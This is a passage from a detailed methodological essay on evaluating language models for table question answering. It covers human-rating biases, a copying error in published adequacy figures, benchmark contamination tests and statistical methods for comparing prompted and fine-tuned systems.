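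Chance could explain part of the gap but not all of it, since two samples of 100 could easily differ by up to about 12 points. Knowing the source of an answer can also affect its rating, and because Chen's exercise covered only GPT-3, whoever rated the answers presumably knew their source. If ten of the 100 answers were borderline and all were marked correct, marking only half of them correct would have lowered the score by five points, to 79%.

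The two evaluations may also have defined faithfulness differently. Nan and colleagues asked whether the table and its highlighted cells supported the answer, while Chen asked only about the table. An answer based on cells outside the highlighted region could therefore fail Nan and colleagues' test but pass Chen's.

An automatic check gives another reason to doubt the 40-point gap in faithfulness. *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a TAPEX model trained on TabFact to check whether the table supported each FeTaQA answer. The model accepted 69% to 73% of the answers from fine-tuned models and 74.6% of those from GPT-3.5 with one demonstration, a gap of two to six points. It is right about 84% of the time on TabFact. If it were equally accurate on supported and unsupported FeTaQA answers,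 a true gap of 40 points would show up as about 27. This evidence is indirect, because the fine-tuned models did not include T5-large and the checker may do worse on FeTaQA's longer sentences. Still, it suggests that the fine-tuned models of the time were more faithful than 50.4% implies.

The scale, the setting and the raters' knowledge could plausibly account for 10 or 15 points of the 29-point gap in correctness. Explaining the whole gap would take several large biases in the same direction and bad luck in the samples. GPT-3 with one or two demonstrations was therefore probably more accurate on FeTaQA than the fine-tuned T5-large, but we can't tell from these ratings by how much.

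### A copying error in the adequacy figures

Chen's table gives the adequacy of the pipeline, T5-large and the reference answers as 23.6, 50.4 and 95.6, the same figures as in its faithfulness column. Nan and colleagues give 8.4, 48.4 and 90.6 in both their 2021 preprint and the journal version published in January 2022. In both versions, a separate table on dataset quality also gives 90.6 for the references. Chen, or someone preparing the table, must have copied the faithfulness column twice.

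The error barely affects the comparison between GPT-3 and T5-large. Correcting it widens GPT-3's lead in adequacy from 27.6 to 29.6 points and brings GPT-3 five points closer to the reference answers. The pipeline's figure changes most, falling from 23.6 to 8.4. The low figure makes sense because the pipeline's first step selected only three cells on average after fine-tuning, while the median question has six highlighted cells. Answers built from half the necessary cells will usually be incomplete, which is hard to see from the wrong figure.

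Later papers repeated the mistake. *TabSQLify* and *H-STAR* both list adequacy as 50.4% for T5-large and 95.6% for the references. In *H-STAR* the error affects a conclusion. Abhyankar and colleagues write that their system resembles human performance, partly by "matching the trend of having higher adequacy over correctness". Their system's adequacy (89.6%) is higher than its correctness (87.6%), but the references' real adequacy (90.6%) is lower than their correctness (92.4%), and only the copying error makes it look higher.

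The label on the row for the reference answers is also misleading. The row contains Nan and colleagues' ratings of those answers, but Chen labels it "Human" and *TabSQLify* labels it "Human (Chen, 2023)", as if Chen had asked people to answer the questions. The reference answers are edited Wikipedia sentences, so a system that scores higher has not outperformed a person who was trying to answer the question.

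The results table in *H-STAR* combines at least three separate sets of ratings: those from 2021, those from *TabSQLify*, and new ones. They don't all measure the same thing. Abhyankar and colleagues define faithfulness as agreement with the final table their system extracted, so if the system discarded a row it needed, an answer based on the remaining table could be wrong and still count as faithful.

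Abhyankar and colleagues also compared their system with *TabSQLify* on 100 questions. Theirs was better on 26, *TabSQLify* was better on 18, and the other 56 were ties. Comparing two answers to the same question avoids most of the problems with copied scores, but both systems here are prompted, so the result doesn't show how prompting compares with fine-tuning.

### How closely the raters agreed

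If raters often disagree about the same answer, its score depends heavily on who rated it. Nan and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. The simpler is the share of pairs of raters who put an answer in the same category. Five raters make ten pairs. If four choose the same category and one chooses another, six of the ten pairs agree, so agreement on that answer is 60%.

Some agreement would occur even if everyone guessed. Randolph's kappa corrects for this by assuming that a guessing rater would choose each of the *k* categories equally often:

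κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *P* is the average agreement over all answers. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as guessing would produce. These are the values for the 100 reference answers:

| Criterion | Ratings of 4 or 5 (%) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 95.0 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Correctness | 92.4 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Adequacy | 90.6 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
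| Faithfulness | 95.6 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The scale had five points, but the published kappas all fit three categories rather than five. For adequacy, *k* = 5 would give (0.88 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.85, whereas *k* = 3 gives the published 0.82. Nan and colleagues seem to have grouped the scores, perhaps into low, middle and high, before calculating agreement. This would make agreement look higher, because a 4 and a 5 would count as the same verdict.

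High agreement is also easy to reach when almost every answer is good. If two raters each gave a high score to 92.4% of the answers at random, they would agree about 86% of the time, close to the real raters' 91%. With 86% as the chance level instead of Randolph's 33%, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. A kappa of 0.86 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the lower figure isn't necessarily fairer, because with so few bad answers the raters had little chance to show that they could recognise one.

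The larger problem is that these values cover only the reference answers. Nan and colleagues report no agreement figure for T5-large's answers, which had far more errors and probably more borderline cases. The same annotators' kappa fell to 0.48 when they rated question complexity, which is more subjective. Chen gives no agreement figure for GPT-3's answers.

### Chen's check of the reasoning chains

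Chen's other human evaluation checked 100 chains of thought, about 90% of which were faithful to the table. Chen suggests that such chains could give people a rationale for the model's decisions. The check doesn't support that use, because it included only chains that led to correct answers.

Someone who reads a chain wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, given that the chain looks sound. On TabFact, GPT-3 with one demonstration and a chain of thought was right 75.5% of the time. Suppose that 90% of the chains behind its correct answers look sound, and let *g* be the share of sound-looking chains behind its wrong answers. The probability that an answer with a sound-looking chain is right is

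0.755 × 0.9 / (0.755 × 0.9 + 0.245 × *g*).

The value of reading a chain depends on *g*, the share of wrong answers that come with plausible chains. If *g* is 10%, an answer with a plausible chain has about a 97% chance of being correct, so reading the chain is very useful. If *g* is 60%, the chance is 82%. If *g* is 90%, it is 75.5%, the same as without reading the chain. Chen's sample is not enough to show which value is right, though some of GPT-3's wrong answers do come with plausible chains, such as one that included the whole world in a list of film markets.

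The 90% also depends on how strict the reader was. Chen presents the answer about the Belgian riders as a case where GPT-3 identified all of them, but its chain left out Gaston Rahier. By the definitions used for FeTaQA, that chain is faithful but not adequate.

The human check also cannot show that GPT-3 used its written reasoning to reach the answer. The reasoning can agree with the table even if the model would have given the same answer without it. To test this, someone would have to alter a step and see whether the answer changed. The fine-tuned table models of 2022 did not write out their reasoning, so the check cannot be used to compare them with GPT-3.

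### Hiding names and sharing raters

Zhao, Liu and colleagues used a better design to evaluate TAG-QA, a fine-tuned system that selects table cells and adds background text from Wikipedia. Three raters scored the reference answers and the answers from six systems on 100 random FeTaQA test items. The raters did not know which model wrote each answer, so a preference for one system could not easily affect their scores. The same raters scored every system on the same scale, so a strict rater would lower every system's scores.

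The paper loses much of this advantage by reporting only an overall score out of 5, which was 3.93 for TAG-QA, 3.81 for T5 and 4.94 for the references. If this is an average of the four criteria, an answer with 5 for fluency, 5 for faithfulness, 4 for adequacy and 1 for correctness would get 3.75, close to T5's average. We therefore can't tell much from the overall score about how often either system was right. The paper also reports no figure for agreement between raters, and its evaluation didn't include a prompted model.

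Even when model names are hidden, a rater may recognise a general-purpose model by its longer answers. This doesn't necessarily bias the result. In *AraTable*, raters gave the short and full versions of Jais's answers the same scores, but they had been told to judge only the meaning.

For a human evaluation that covers both prompted and fine-tuned models, there is Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' study of LogicNLG, a benchmark on which a system writes five true statements about a table. Raters marked each statement as supported or not, and scored its fluency from 1 to 5. These are some of the averages:

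| Model | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| PLOG, fine-tuned | 4.23 | 0.77 |
| LoFT, fine-tuned | 4.42 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna, two demonstrations | 4.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2, two demonstrations | 4.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, two demonstrations | 4.77 | 0.92 |

The prompted models in this table, which all used a chain of thought, varied in faithfulness. GPT-4 beat the best fine-tuned model by 11 points, Llama 2 was about level with it, and Vicuna was eight points behind it. All the prompted models were more fluent than all the fine-tuned ones, so a rater asked only for a general impression might well have preferred Vicuna to LoFT, even though Vicuna's statements were less often true.

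But LogicNLG can't replace FeTaQA. In LogicNLG the system chooses what to write, so it can raise its faithfulness by sticking to easy facts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to make one numerical comparison after another without demonstrations. FeTaQA prevents this because each question fixes what the answer has to be about.

*QGEval* (2024) comes closer to a matched comparison, though it tests question writing and involves no tables. It includes human scores from 1 to 3 for the same Flan-T5 models with few-shot prompting and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. The largest model scored 0.05 points higher on fluency when prompted than when tuned. The next size down scored 0.105 points higher on conciseness when prompted, but its prompted version had the lowest clarity score of all the systems. The differences in fluency and conciseness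 were statistically significant but very small. An overall score would have hidden that the same prompted model could be near the top on one criterion and last on another.

More recent work on tables often uses language models as judges. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* cites four studies that use them and three that use human evaluation. *From Table to Cell* (2026) used GPT-5-nano to check the factual correctness of 185 FeTaQA answers, whereas Nan and colleagues and Chen had used people. *ListQA* used human graders, who applied the same criteria to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model. All three are general-purpose models, so these ratings can't show how a fine-tuned table specialist would compare.

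## Whether the models have seen the test before

A human rater can tell whether an answer is correct, but not whether the model worked it out from the table or remembered it. All four benchmarks take their tables from public Wikipedia pages. WikiTableQuestions has been online since 2015, TabFact since 2019, and FeTaQA and FEVEROUS since 2021, so all four predate the training of nearly every current language model.

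Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or the pages they came from. If part of a model's score comes from memorization, the score overstates how well the model will do on a company's private tables. Developers rarely check for this. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found only one paper on tabular language models that explicitly addresses contamination.

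### Three kinds of exposure

A model's training data may include the Wikipedia page on the 1971 Trans-AMA series. Even without the table in its prompt, the model might then correctly answer that Sylvain Geboers won three rounds, but it would still have to add up the Belgian wins. This exposure is hard to avoid, and it also affects specialists such as TAPAS, which Google pre-trained on Wikipedia tables.

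The problem is more serious if the training data contains the test question with its answer, perhaps from a copy of the benchmark in a public code repository. The model could then write "7" without reading the table or adding any numbers.

A general-purpose model may also have trained on the benchmark's training set. Developers use large collections of solved tasks, which they often keep private, to teach these models to follow instructions. If a collection includes the 14,152 training questions of WikiTableQuestions, the model is partly tuned for that benchmark, even if the evaluator shows it only one demonstration. This wouldn't leak test answers, and it is no more improper than training a specialist.

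Outsiders usually can't check what is in the instruction data. Table-R1's training raised both base models by at least 25 points on WikiTableQuestions, and they would probably have gained less if they had already been trained heavily on the same questions. This is weak evidence, though, because the training also taught them to reason at length.

### Completing a table from memory

One way to look for exposure is to show a model part of a table and ask for the rest. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They studied prediction on tabular datasets, such as whether a Titanic passenger survived, and not table question answering. They used four tests:

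- In the header test, the model sees the first rows of the data file and has to continue it word for word.
- In the row completion test, it sees consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to write the next one.
- In the feature completion test, it has to fill in one distinctive value, such as a name, in an otherwise complete row.
- In the first token test, it has to give only the first token of the next row.

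Nobody can work out a flower's exact measurements from those of the flower in the previous row, so a model that repeatedly gets them right must have seen the data. Failing to reproduce them is much weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen the data, because it may have memorised rows that the prompt doesn't bring out.

Both models could continue the opening rows of all six popular datasets in the study, and GPT-4 could also reproduce rows from elsewhere in four of them. Neither showed signs of memorising the five datasets that were not freely available online before 2022.

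Bordt and colleagues then measured how much this helped with prediction. They put 20 solved examples in the prompt and presented each dataset in several forms. One form had slightly changed digits and disguised names. Another also had reworded column headings and rounded numbers. These are GPT-4's accuracies, in percent, on five of the memorised datasets:

| Dataset | Original | Digits and names changed | Also reworded and rounded |
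|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 |
| Adult | 81 | 81 | 79 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 |

Accuracy fell by about six points on average, and Titanic accounts for half of that. The same changes made no significant difference on the unfamiliar datasets, so they had not made the task itself harder. Memory clearly inflated some few-shot scores, by between one and 16 points.

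Completion tests are harder to interpret for Wikipedia tables than for flower measurements. A model could have learned who raced in 1971 from other pages, and a table sorted by place is partly predictable. *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) asked models to write whole tables from only a description and the column names, and found that their success depended on the table's size, numerical content and popularity. Completing a well-known table therefore shows that a model knows the facts, but not that it has seen the benchmark's questions.

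Word-for-word tests can also be too strict. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) gave the row completion test to six open-weight models on the Adult dataset, and none of them reproduced a single row in 250 attempts. The paper uses multiple-choice questions instead. For the motocross table, one question might give Geboers's row without his wins and offer five possible values. Another might show five complete rows, only one of which is real.

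They found contamination in four of eight popular datasets. However, they count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing, which it might do just by picking typical values. They separately compare models with a program that always picks the statistically most likely option, and beating that program is stronger evidence of contamination.

### Hiding the table

For question answering, a more direct test is to ask the question without the table. In *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024) tried this on WikiTableQuestions with 12 Llama and Mistral models, and also tried removing or replacing the answer in the table. The table below gives average exact-match accuracy in percent.

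| What the model received | Six large models | Six small models |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 36 | 25 |
| Answer replaced by one of the same type | 21 | 14 |
| Answer replaced by a nonsense string | 14 | 10 |
| Answer removed | 7 | 3 |
| No table | 6 | 2 |

Without the table, the large models got 6% right on WikiTableQuestions, or about 12 of 204 questions. They got 1% right on TAT-QA, which uses financial reports, and none on SciTab, which uses scientific tables. Familiarity with Wikipedia may inflate scores on WikiTableQuestions, as Bhandari and colleagues suggest, but small counts are also easier to guess than figures from a company's accounts. The SciTab result is also weak evidence about memory. A score of zero is far below chance on a task that asks for verdicts, so the models must have failed to give usable answers.

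Hiding the table can also underestimate how much a model has memorised. The question "Total wins by belgian riders?" doesn't identify the series, so a model that had memorised the whole table might not recall the right one. When only the answer was removed, the rest of the table could serve as a reminder, yet the large models still got only 7% right. So these models, released in 2023 and 2024, could rarely answer from memory alone. Newer and larger models may have memorised more.

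Wang and colleagues blocked attention to the table in the early layers of five models, and accuracy fell by 44 to 65 points. The five included table specialists (TAMA and Table-R1 models) and general-purpose models, so both kinds rely heavily on the table. But a model can rely on the table for most questions and still have memorized the answers to some.

### Changing the answer

Another test is to change the table so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. For example, the WikiTableQuestions question "What was the first venue for the Asian Games?" refers to a table of one athlete's competitions, where the first Asian Games listed were in Bangkok. The first Asian Games in history were in New Delhi. If the evaluator replaces Bangkok with Beijing, a model that reads the table will answer Beijing, one that remembers the test item will answer Bangkok, and one that relies on general knowledge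 will answer New Delhi.

Bhandari and colleagues made changes like this, and the large models' accuracy fell from 36% to 21%. Using a nonsense string instead lowered it further, to 14%. A nonsense string contradicts memory no more than Beijing does, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Models may avoid answers that look wrong. Some of the new reference answers may also be incorrect. If a question asks for the earliest year and 1996 is changed to 2010, the earliest year is now somewhere else in the table. Measuring the effect of memory would require counting how often a model gave the old answer, but Bhandari and colleagues report only accuracy.

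In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) took a football database and changed facts such as capitals, stadiums and players' birth dates, while keeping the tables consistent with one another. They asked 214 matched questions about each version. A program computed every answer from the altered data, which avoided the problem of incorrect references. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original and altered data.

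| Model | Lookup in one table | Lookup across tables | Several reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98 → 100 | 95 → 89 | 95 → 89 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 95 → 85 | 77 → 58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 → 97 | 90 → 70 | 66 → 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89 → 69 | 78 → 35 | 41 → 31 |

The three stronger models had almost no trouble reading a single altered cell, but did worse when they had to combine facts. GPT-5.4-Mini's overall score fell from 90% to 80%. Wang and Liu read the explanations behind changed answers and found that many cited real-world facts that the tables contradicted. They did not tell the models to reason step by step, which might have helped. They also did not test the models without tables or count how many wrong answers matched the original data, so the share of errors due to memory is unknown.

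Even if a model has never seen the test, it can score higher on a benchmark whose tables are true by relying on facts it already knows, such as a country's capital. A user with unusual or recently changed data won't get that benefit. An evaluator can remove much of this advantage by inventing new names for the people and places in a table, as *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) does in a study of how language models correct errors in data.

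Changing only the prompt is less effective. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a table benchmark, presents each item in 35 ways, on the theory that memory is tied to exact wording. A model that succeeded on only one version would score 2.8% for the item. Varying the presentation may work for memorised test items, but a model that knows when a politician took office will know it in any format.

### Data newer than the model

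A model can't have memorised a table that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. In one experiment by Bordt and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted the next day's value of the Nasdaq share index. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, before its training data ended, and 1.30% for 2022. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022.

For table questions, the new data also has to be as hard as the old. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, tried to achieve this for text-to-SQL with Termite, a new collection they wrote to resemble Spider and put behind a password to keep it out of training data. Ten people chose the right query about equally often for both collections (91% for Spider and 94% for Termite).

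When Ranaldi and colleagues hid a quarter of the column names, GPT-3.5 restored 33% of them in Spider and 13% in Termite. It also wrote correct queries for 90% of Spider's easy questions and 74% of Termite's. On hard questions it scored 49% on Spider and 28% on Termite, and on the hardest about 31% on both. Results varied so much between databases that the larger of these gaps are only about twice their standard errors. The gaps suggest that Spider scores were inflated, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

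Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *SPENCE*, kept the databases but generated ten paraphrases of each question, ordered them by how much the sentence structure had changed, and tested six general-purpose models. The most heavily restructured paraphrases lowered every model's accuracy by more than 10 points on Spider (2018) but hardly changed accuracy on BIRD (2023). Safarzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign that the models had more exposure to the older benchmark.

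A model could also do worse on a paraphrased question without ever having seen the original, because the paraphrase may remove a hint. In one of the paper's own examples, a Spider question asks for "all distinct countries" of certain singers, and the correct query uses the SQL keyword DISTINCT. The paraphrase says "unique countries", and the model left the keyword out. BIRD isn't a clean example of unseen data either, since it was public before any of the six models came out.

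### Why trouble with shuffled tables proves little

Many models do worse on rearranged tables, but that doesn't necessarily mean they had memorised the originals. Liu and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-3.5 on WikiTableQuestions by shuffling a table's rows, transposing the table so that its rows became columns, or doing both.

| Table | Reasoning in words | Reasoning with Python |
|---|---|---|
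| Original | 59.5 | 55.9 |
| Rows shuffled | 52.2 | 47.9 |
| Transposed | 51.1 | 12.5 |
| Transposed and shuffled | 37.5 | 9.0 |

The results with Python collapse because the code looks for column headings in the first row, and in a transposed table they are in the first column. Reading a transposed table is also harder because Geboers's country and wins are no longer next to his name, so the model has to find the matching position in several long rows. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to transpose tables itself, it succeeded only about half the time.

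Shuffling rows can even change the right answer. When Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024) built the robustness benchmark *FREB-TQA*, they removed about 10% of WikiTableQuestions items because they depend on the table's layout, such as questions about the first row. If GPT-3.5 had answered 59.5% of such questions correctly before shuffling and none after, it would have lost about six points from these questions alone, out of the 7.3 it lost when reasoning in words. That is an upper limit, since not all of these questions depend on row order. Bhandari and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. When rows were moved, their large models lost six points on WikiTableQuestions and three on TAT-QA, where Zhou and colleagues removed only about 3% of the questions.

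Memorisation could also make a model less fragile, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it however the table is arranged. Ranaldi and colleagues applied this reasoning when they removed sample data and the links between database tables. GPT-3.5's accuracy on easy questions fell from 74% to 62% on Termite but stayed at about 90% on Spider, which they take as a sign that the model had already seen Spider's databases. Bordt and colleagues instead treated a loss of accuracy as the sign of memorisation, because their changes made the data harder to recognise without making the task harder. Since stable and falling accuracy can both point to contamination, researchers also need to try the same change on unfamiliar data.

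Models also have trouble with rearranged tables outside the old Wikipedia benchmarks. Wolff and Hulsebos found that structural changes, missing values and duplicate entries hurt the performance of most of the general-purpose models they tested on TQA-Bench. Fine-tuning does not reliably prevent such problems either. Zhou and colleagues tested both fine-tuned and prompted systems and found none that was consistently robust.

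### When both sides have seen the test

Today's specialists usually start from general-purpose models, so they also start with whatever those models had memorised. The objection that a prompted model did well only because it had seen the benchmark can therefore apply to specialists too.

Suppose that a system answers a share *m* of the test items from memory and gets a share *a* of the others right. Its score is

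*m* + (1 − *m*)*a*.

If a prompted and a fine-tuned system have the same *m*, the gap between their scores is (1 − *m*) times the gap in *a*. With *m* at 10%, a true lead of ten points shrinks to nine. Equal contamination makes the two approaches look more alike than they are, but it doesn't change which one is ahead.

This defence works for a matched comparison but is much weaker when a large prompted model is compared with a small specialist, because larger models tend to memorise more. If the large model has memorised 10% of the items and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 73.0%. A specialist that has memorised 2% and gets 72% of the rest right scores 72.6%, so the less capable system gets the slightly higher score. Even with the same base model, fine-tuning could change *m*. Training on the answer format might make memorised answers easier to produce, or the new training might overwrite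 them.

To find out whether contamination helps one side more, an evaluator could write new questions about tables newer than both models and compare how far each system falls:

*D* = [*S*(prompted, old) − *S*(prompted, new)] − [*S*(tuned, old) − *S*(tuned, new)].

If the prompted system drops from 80% to 72% and the tuned one from 82% to 79%, *D* is five points, which suggests that the old benchmark favoured the prompted system. The new questions should follow the same writing and answer rules as the old ones. Otherwise the specialist may lose points just because the style is unfamiliar, which would hide some of the advantage the prompted system gets from memory. As a second check, the evaluator can alter the tables so that they show different answers, then count how often each system still gives the original one.

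A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train two copies of an open model further, include the test questions and answers in the training data of only one, and try both prompting and fine-tuning on each copy. Bordt and colleagues write that they would ideally have inserted datasets into the training data at random. For table questions, such an experiment would show directly how many points each method gains when the model has already seen the test.

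## How to run a fair comparison

Suppose an evaluator compares three systems for answering questions about tables, using the test questions of WikiTableQuestions. The first is a prompted frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models on sale), such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The second is the open model Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the task. The third is Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, prompted with solved examples.

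| Pair | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|
| Tuned 8B and prompted 8B | What changing the weights adds |
| Prompted frontier model and tuned 8B | Which system to use |
| Prompted frontier model and prompted 8B | What a more capable model adds when both are prompted |

Only the first pair is a matched comparison, and it is fair only if the small model is prompted well. In Zhang and colleagues' test on TabFact, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.7% to 82.6%. But the starting model did worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable verdict. Some of the gain came from learning to give one at all, which a prompt with a couple of demonstrations might also have taught it.

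### What to settle before the first run

The evaluator first sets a budget of labelled examples, say 2,000, and splits it into 1,600 for training or demonstrations and 400 for choosing settings. The evaluator uses the 400 to pick the learning rate and checkpoint for the tuned model, and the wording and set of demonstrations for the prompted models. WikiTableQuestions has about ten questions per table, so all the questions about one table should go into either the 1,600 or the 400.

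A prompt with two demonstrations leaves most of the available labeled examples unused, so the result of the comparison may depend on how many there are. Repeating it with 20, 200 and 2,000 labels available to both systems would show where fine-tuning starts to help. When the goal is to choose a system to use, the evaluator can give the frontier model fewer labels if that is how people would really use it, as long as the evaluator reports how many each system received.

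Benchmark designers can also limit how many labelled examples are available. RAFT, a collection of 11 practical text tasks, provides 50 labelled examples per task and no validation set, and its organisers keep the test labels private. Liu, Tam and colleagues tested their method on RAFT. They used the same training settings for every task, so they used no labels to adjust them.

All three systems should receive the same tables in full. In Zhang and colleagues' version of WikiTableQuestions, the median input, including the instructions, is 709 tokens and the longest is 2,688. Current models can easily handle inputs of that length, so there is no longer a reason to shorten these tables.

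The output limit also matters. Zhang and colleagues allowed TableLlama 64 tokens per answer on WikiTableQuestions and TabFact, which leaves almost no room for written reasoning. If one model can reason at length and the other can't, the comparison is partly a test of reasoning. Tool access should match too, so either all three systems can run Python on the table or none can. An evaluator who cares about both situations can run the whole comparison twice.

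The same scorer should mark every system's answers. If the scorer uses a language model as a judge, people should check a sample of the model's verdicts for each system without knowing which system wrote which answer.

Finally, before running the models on the test set, the evaluator writes down which comparison is the main one and how large a difference would matter.

### How precise a single score is

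Chen's raters judged 84 of 100 GPT-3 answers correct. Another 100 questions would probably have given a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For right-or-wrong scores, a good choice is the Wilson interval,

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

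where *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96. For 84 out of 100 it runs from 75.6% to 89.9%. These are the intervals for the same score on larger samples:

| Test | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items | 84 | 75.6 to 89.9 |
| 200 items | 168 | 78.3 to 88.4 |
| 500 items | 420 | 80.5 to 87.0 |
| FeTaQA, full test set | 1,683 of 2,003 | 82.3 to 85.5 |
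| WikiTableQuestions, full test set | 3,649 of 4,344 | 82.9 to 85.1 |
| TabFact, full test set | 10,734 of 12,779 | 83.4 to 84.6 |

To halve the width of an interval, an evaluator needs about four times as many questions.

Many papers use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against it for small samples. In its simulations with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets 20 out of 20, because its interval runs from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for scores of this kind. On the full test sets, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

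Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, but ten questions about one table are not. If a model misreads the headings, it may get several of them wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for this:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

SE is the standard error, roughly half the 95% margin of error. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions about the same table, *s*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s̄* is the average score. If each table has *m* questions with results correlated at *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). With ten questions per table and a correlation of 0.1, the margin on WikiTableQuestions would grow from 1.1 points to 1.5.

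Miller found that correcting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator who can run only 400 questions from WikiTableQuestions should therefore take one from each of 400 tables rather than ten from each of 40.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

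When two systems answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their averages. Pyo and colleagues published the counts needed for such a comparison when they compared their code-writing specialist with Table-R1 on WikiTableQuestions.

| | Code system right | Code system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Table-R1 right | 2,783 | 768 |
| Table-R1 wrong | 315 | 478 |

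Table-R1 got 3,551 questions right (81.7%) and the code system 3,098 (71.3%), a gap of 10.4 points. (Pyo and colleagues print 70.9% for the code system, which would be 18 fewer questions.)

Only the 1,083 questions that exactly one system got right are evidence of which is better. If the systems were equally accurate, each would get about 541 of these right, give or take 32. The actual split was 768 to 315, which is far too uneven to be luck in the choice of questions. McNemar's test measures this by dividing the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, which gives 453/√1,083 = 13.8. Anything above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

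The margin of error shows what pairing gains. If the two systems had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*} = 0.90 points,

and the 95% interval would run from 8.7 to 12.2 points. With pairing, it is

√[(*d* − *g*²) / *n*] = 0.74 points,

where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one system got right (24.9%) and *g* is the gap. The interval shrinks to between 9.0 and 11.9 points. To get the same precision without pairing, Pyo and colleagues would have needed about 48% more questions.

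Pairing helps because both systems get many of the same questions wrong. They were both right on 2,783 questions, compared with the roughly 2,530 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. A sample with too many hard questions lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference. The tuned and prompted versions of one small model may share even more mistakes, which would make the matched comparison even more precise.

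With small samples, the evaluator can calculate the exact probability of a split in the questions that only one system gets right. Suppose one system alone is right on 12 of 100 questions and the other alone on five. The gap is seven points, but two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time.

The same reasoning gives the number of questions to plan for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *g*, the evaluator needs about

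*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *g*²

questions. If *d* is 25%, as it was for Pyo and colleagues' systems, a five-point gap requires 785 questions and a three-point gap about 2,200. Miller's example needs only 969 for three points, but it assumes less noisy scores than simple right-or-wrong marks. All 4,344 questions of WikiTableQuestions are enough for a gap of about two points. With 500 questions, the gap has to be about six points, which is larger than many of the differences that researchers have reported between prompted and fine-tuned systems.

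To support a claim that two systems match, the evaluator chooses a margin in advance and checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside it. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because the test may have been too small to detect a gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses bounds of this kind to test whether a model's behaviour has stayed the same. For example, an evaluator might claim that a prompted model comes within one point of a specialist on TabFact. If exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the 12,779 statements, the margin of error is about 0.55 points, so the measured gap would have to be below 0.45 points.

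Comparing three systems in pairs takes three tests, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and use the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A simple remedy is to require a z-score of 2.39 instead of 1.96 in each test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) offers a single statistical model for any number of systems that also accounts for groups of related questions.

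### Variation between runs

These intervals don't account for variation from changing the prompt, the demonstrations or the training run. Mosbach and colleagues combined their ten sets of labelled examples with up to three prompt patterns, giving up to 30 runs per setting. Their largest prompted model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 61.7% on RTE, while its best runs reached 74.9% and 66.8%. Reporting only the best run would have overstated the average by 3.5 points on MNLI and 5.1 points on RTE.

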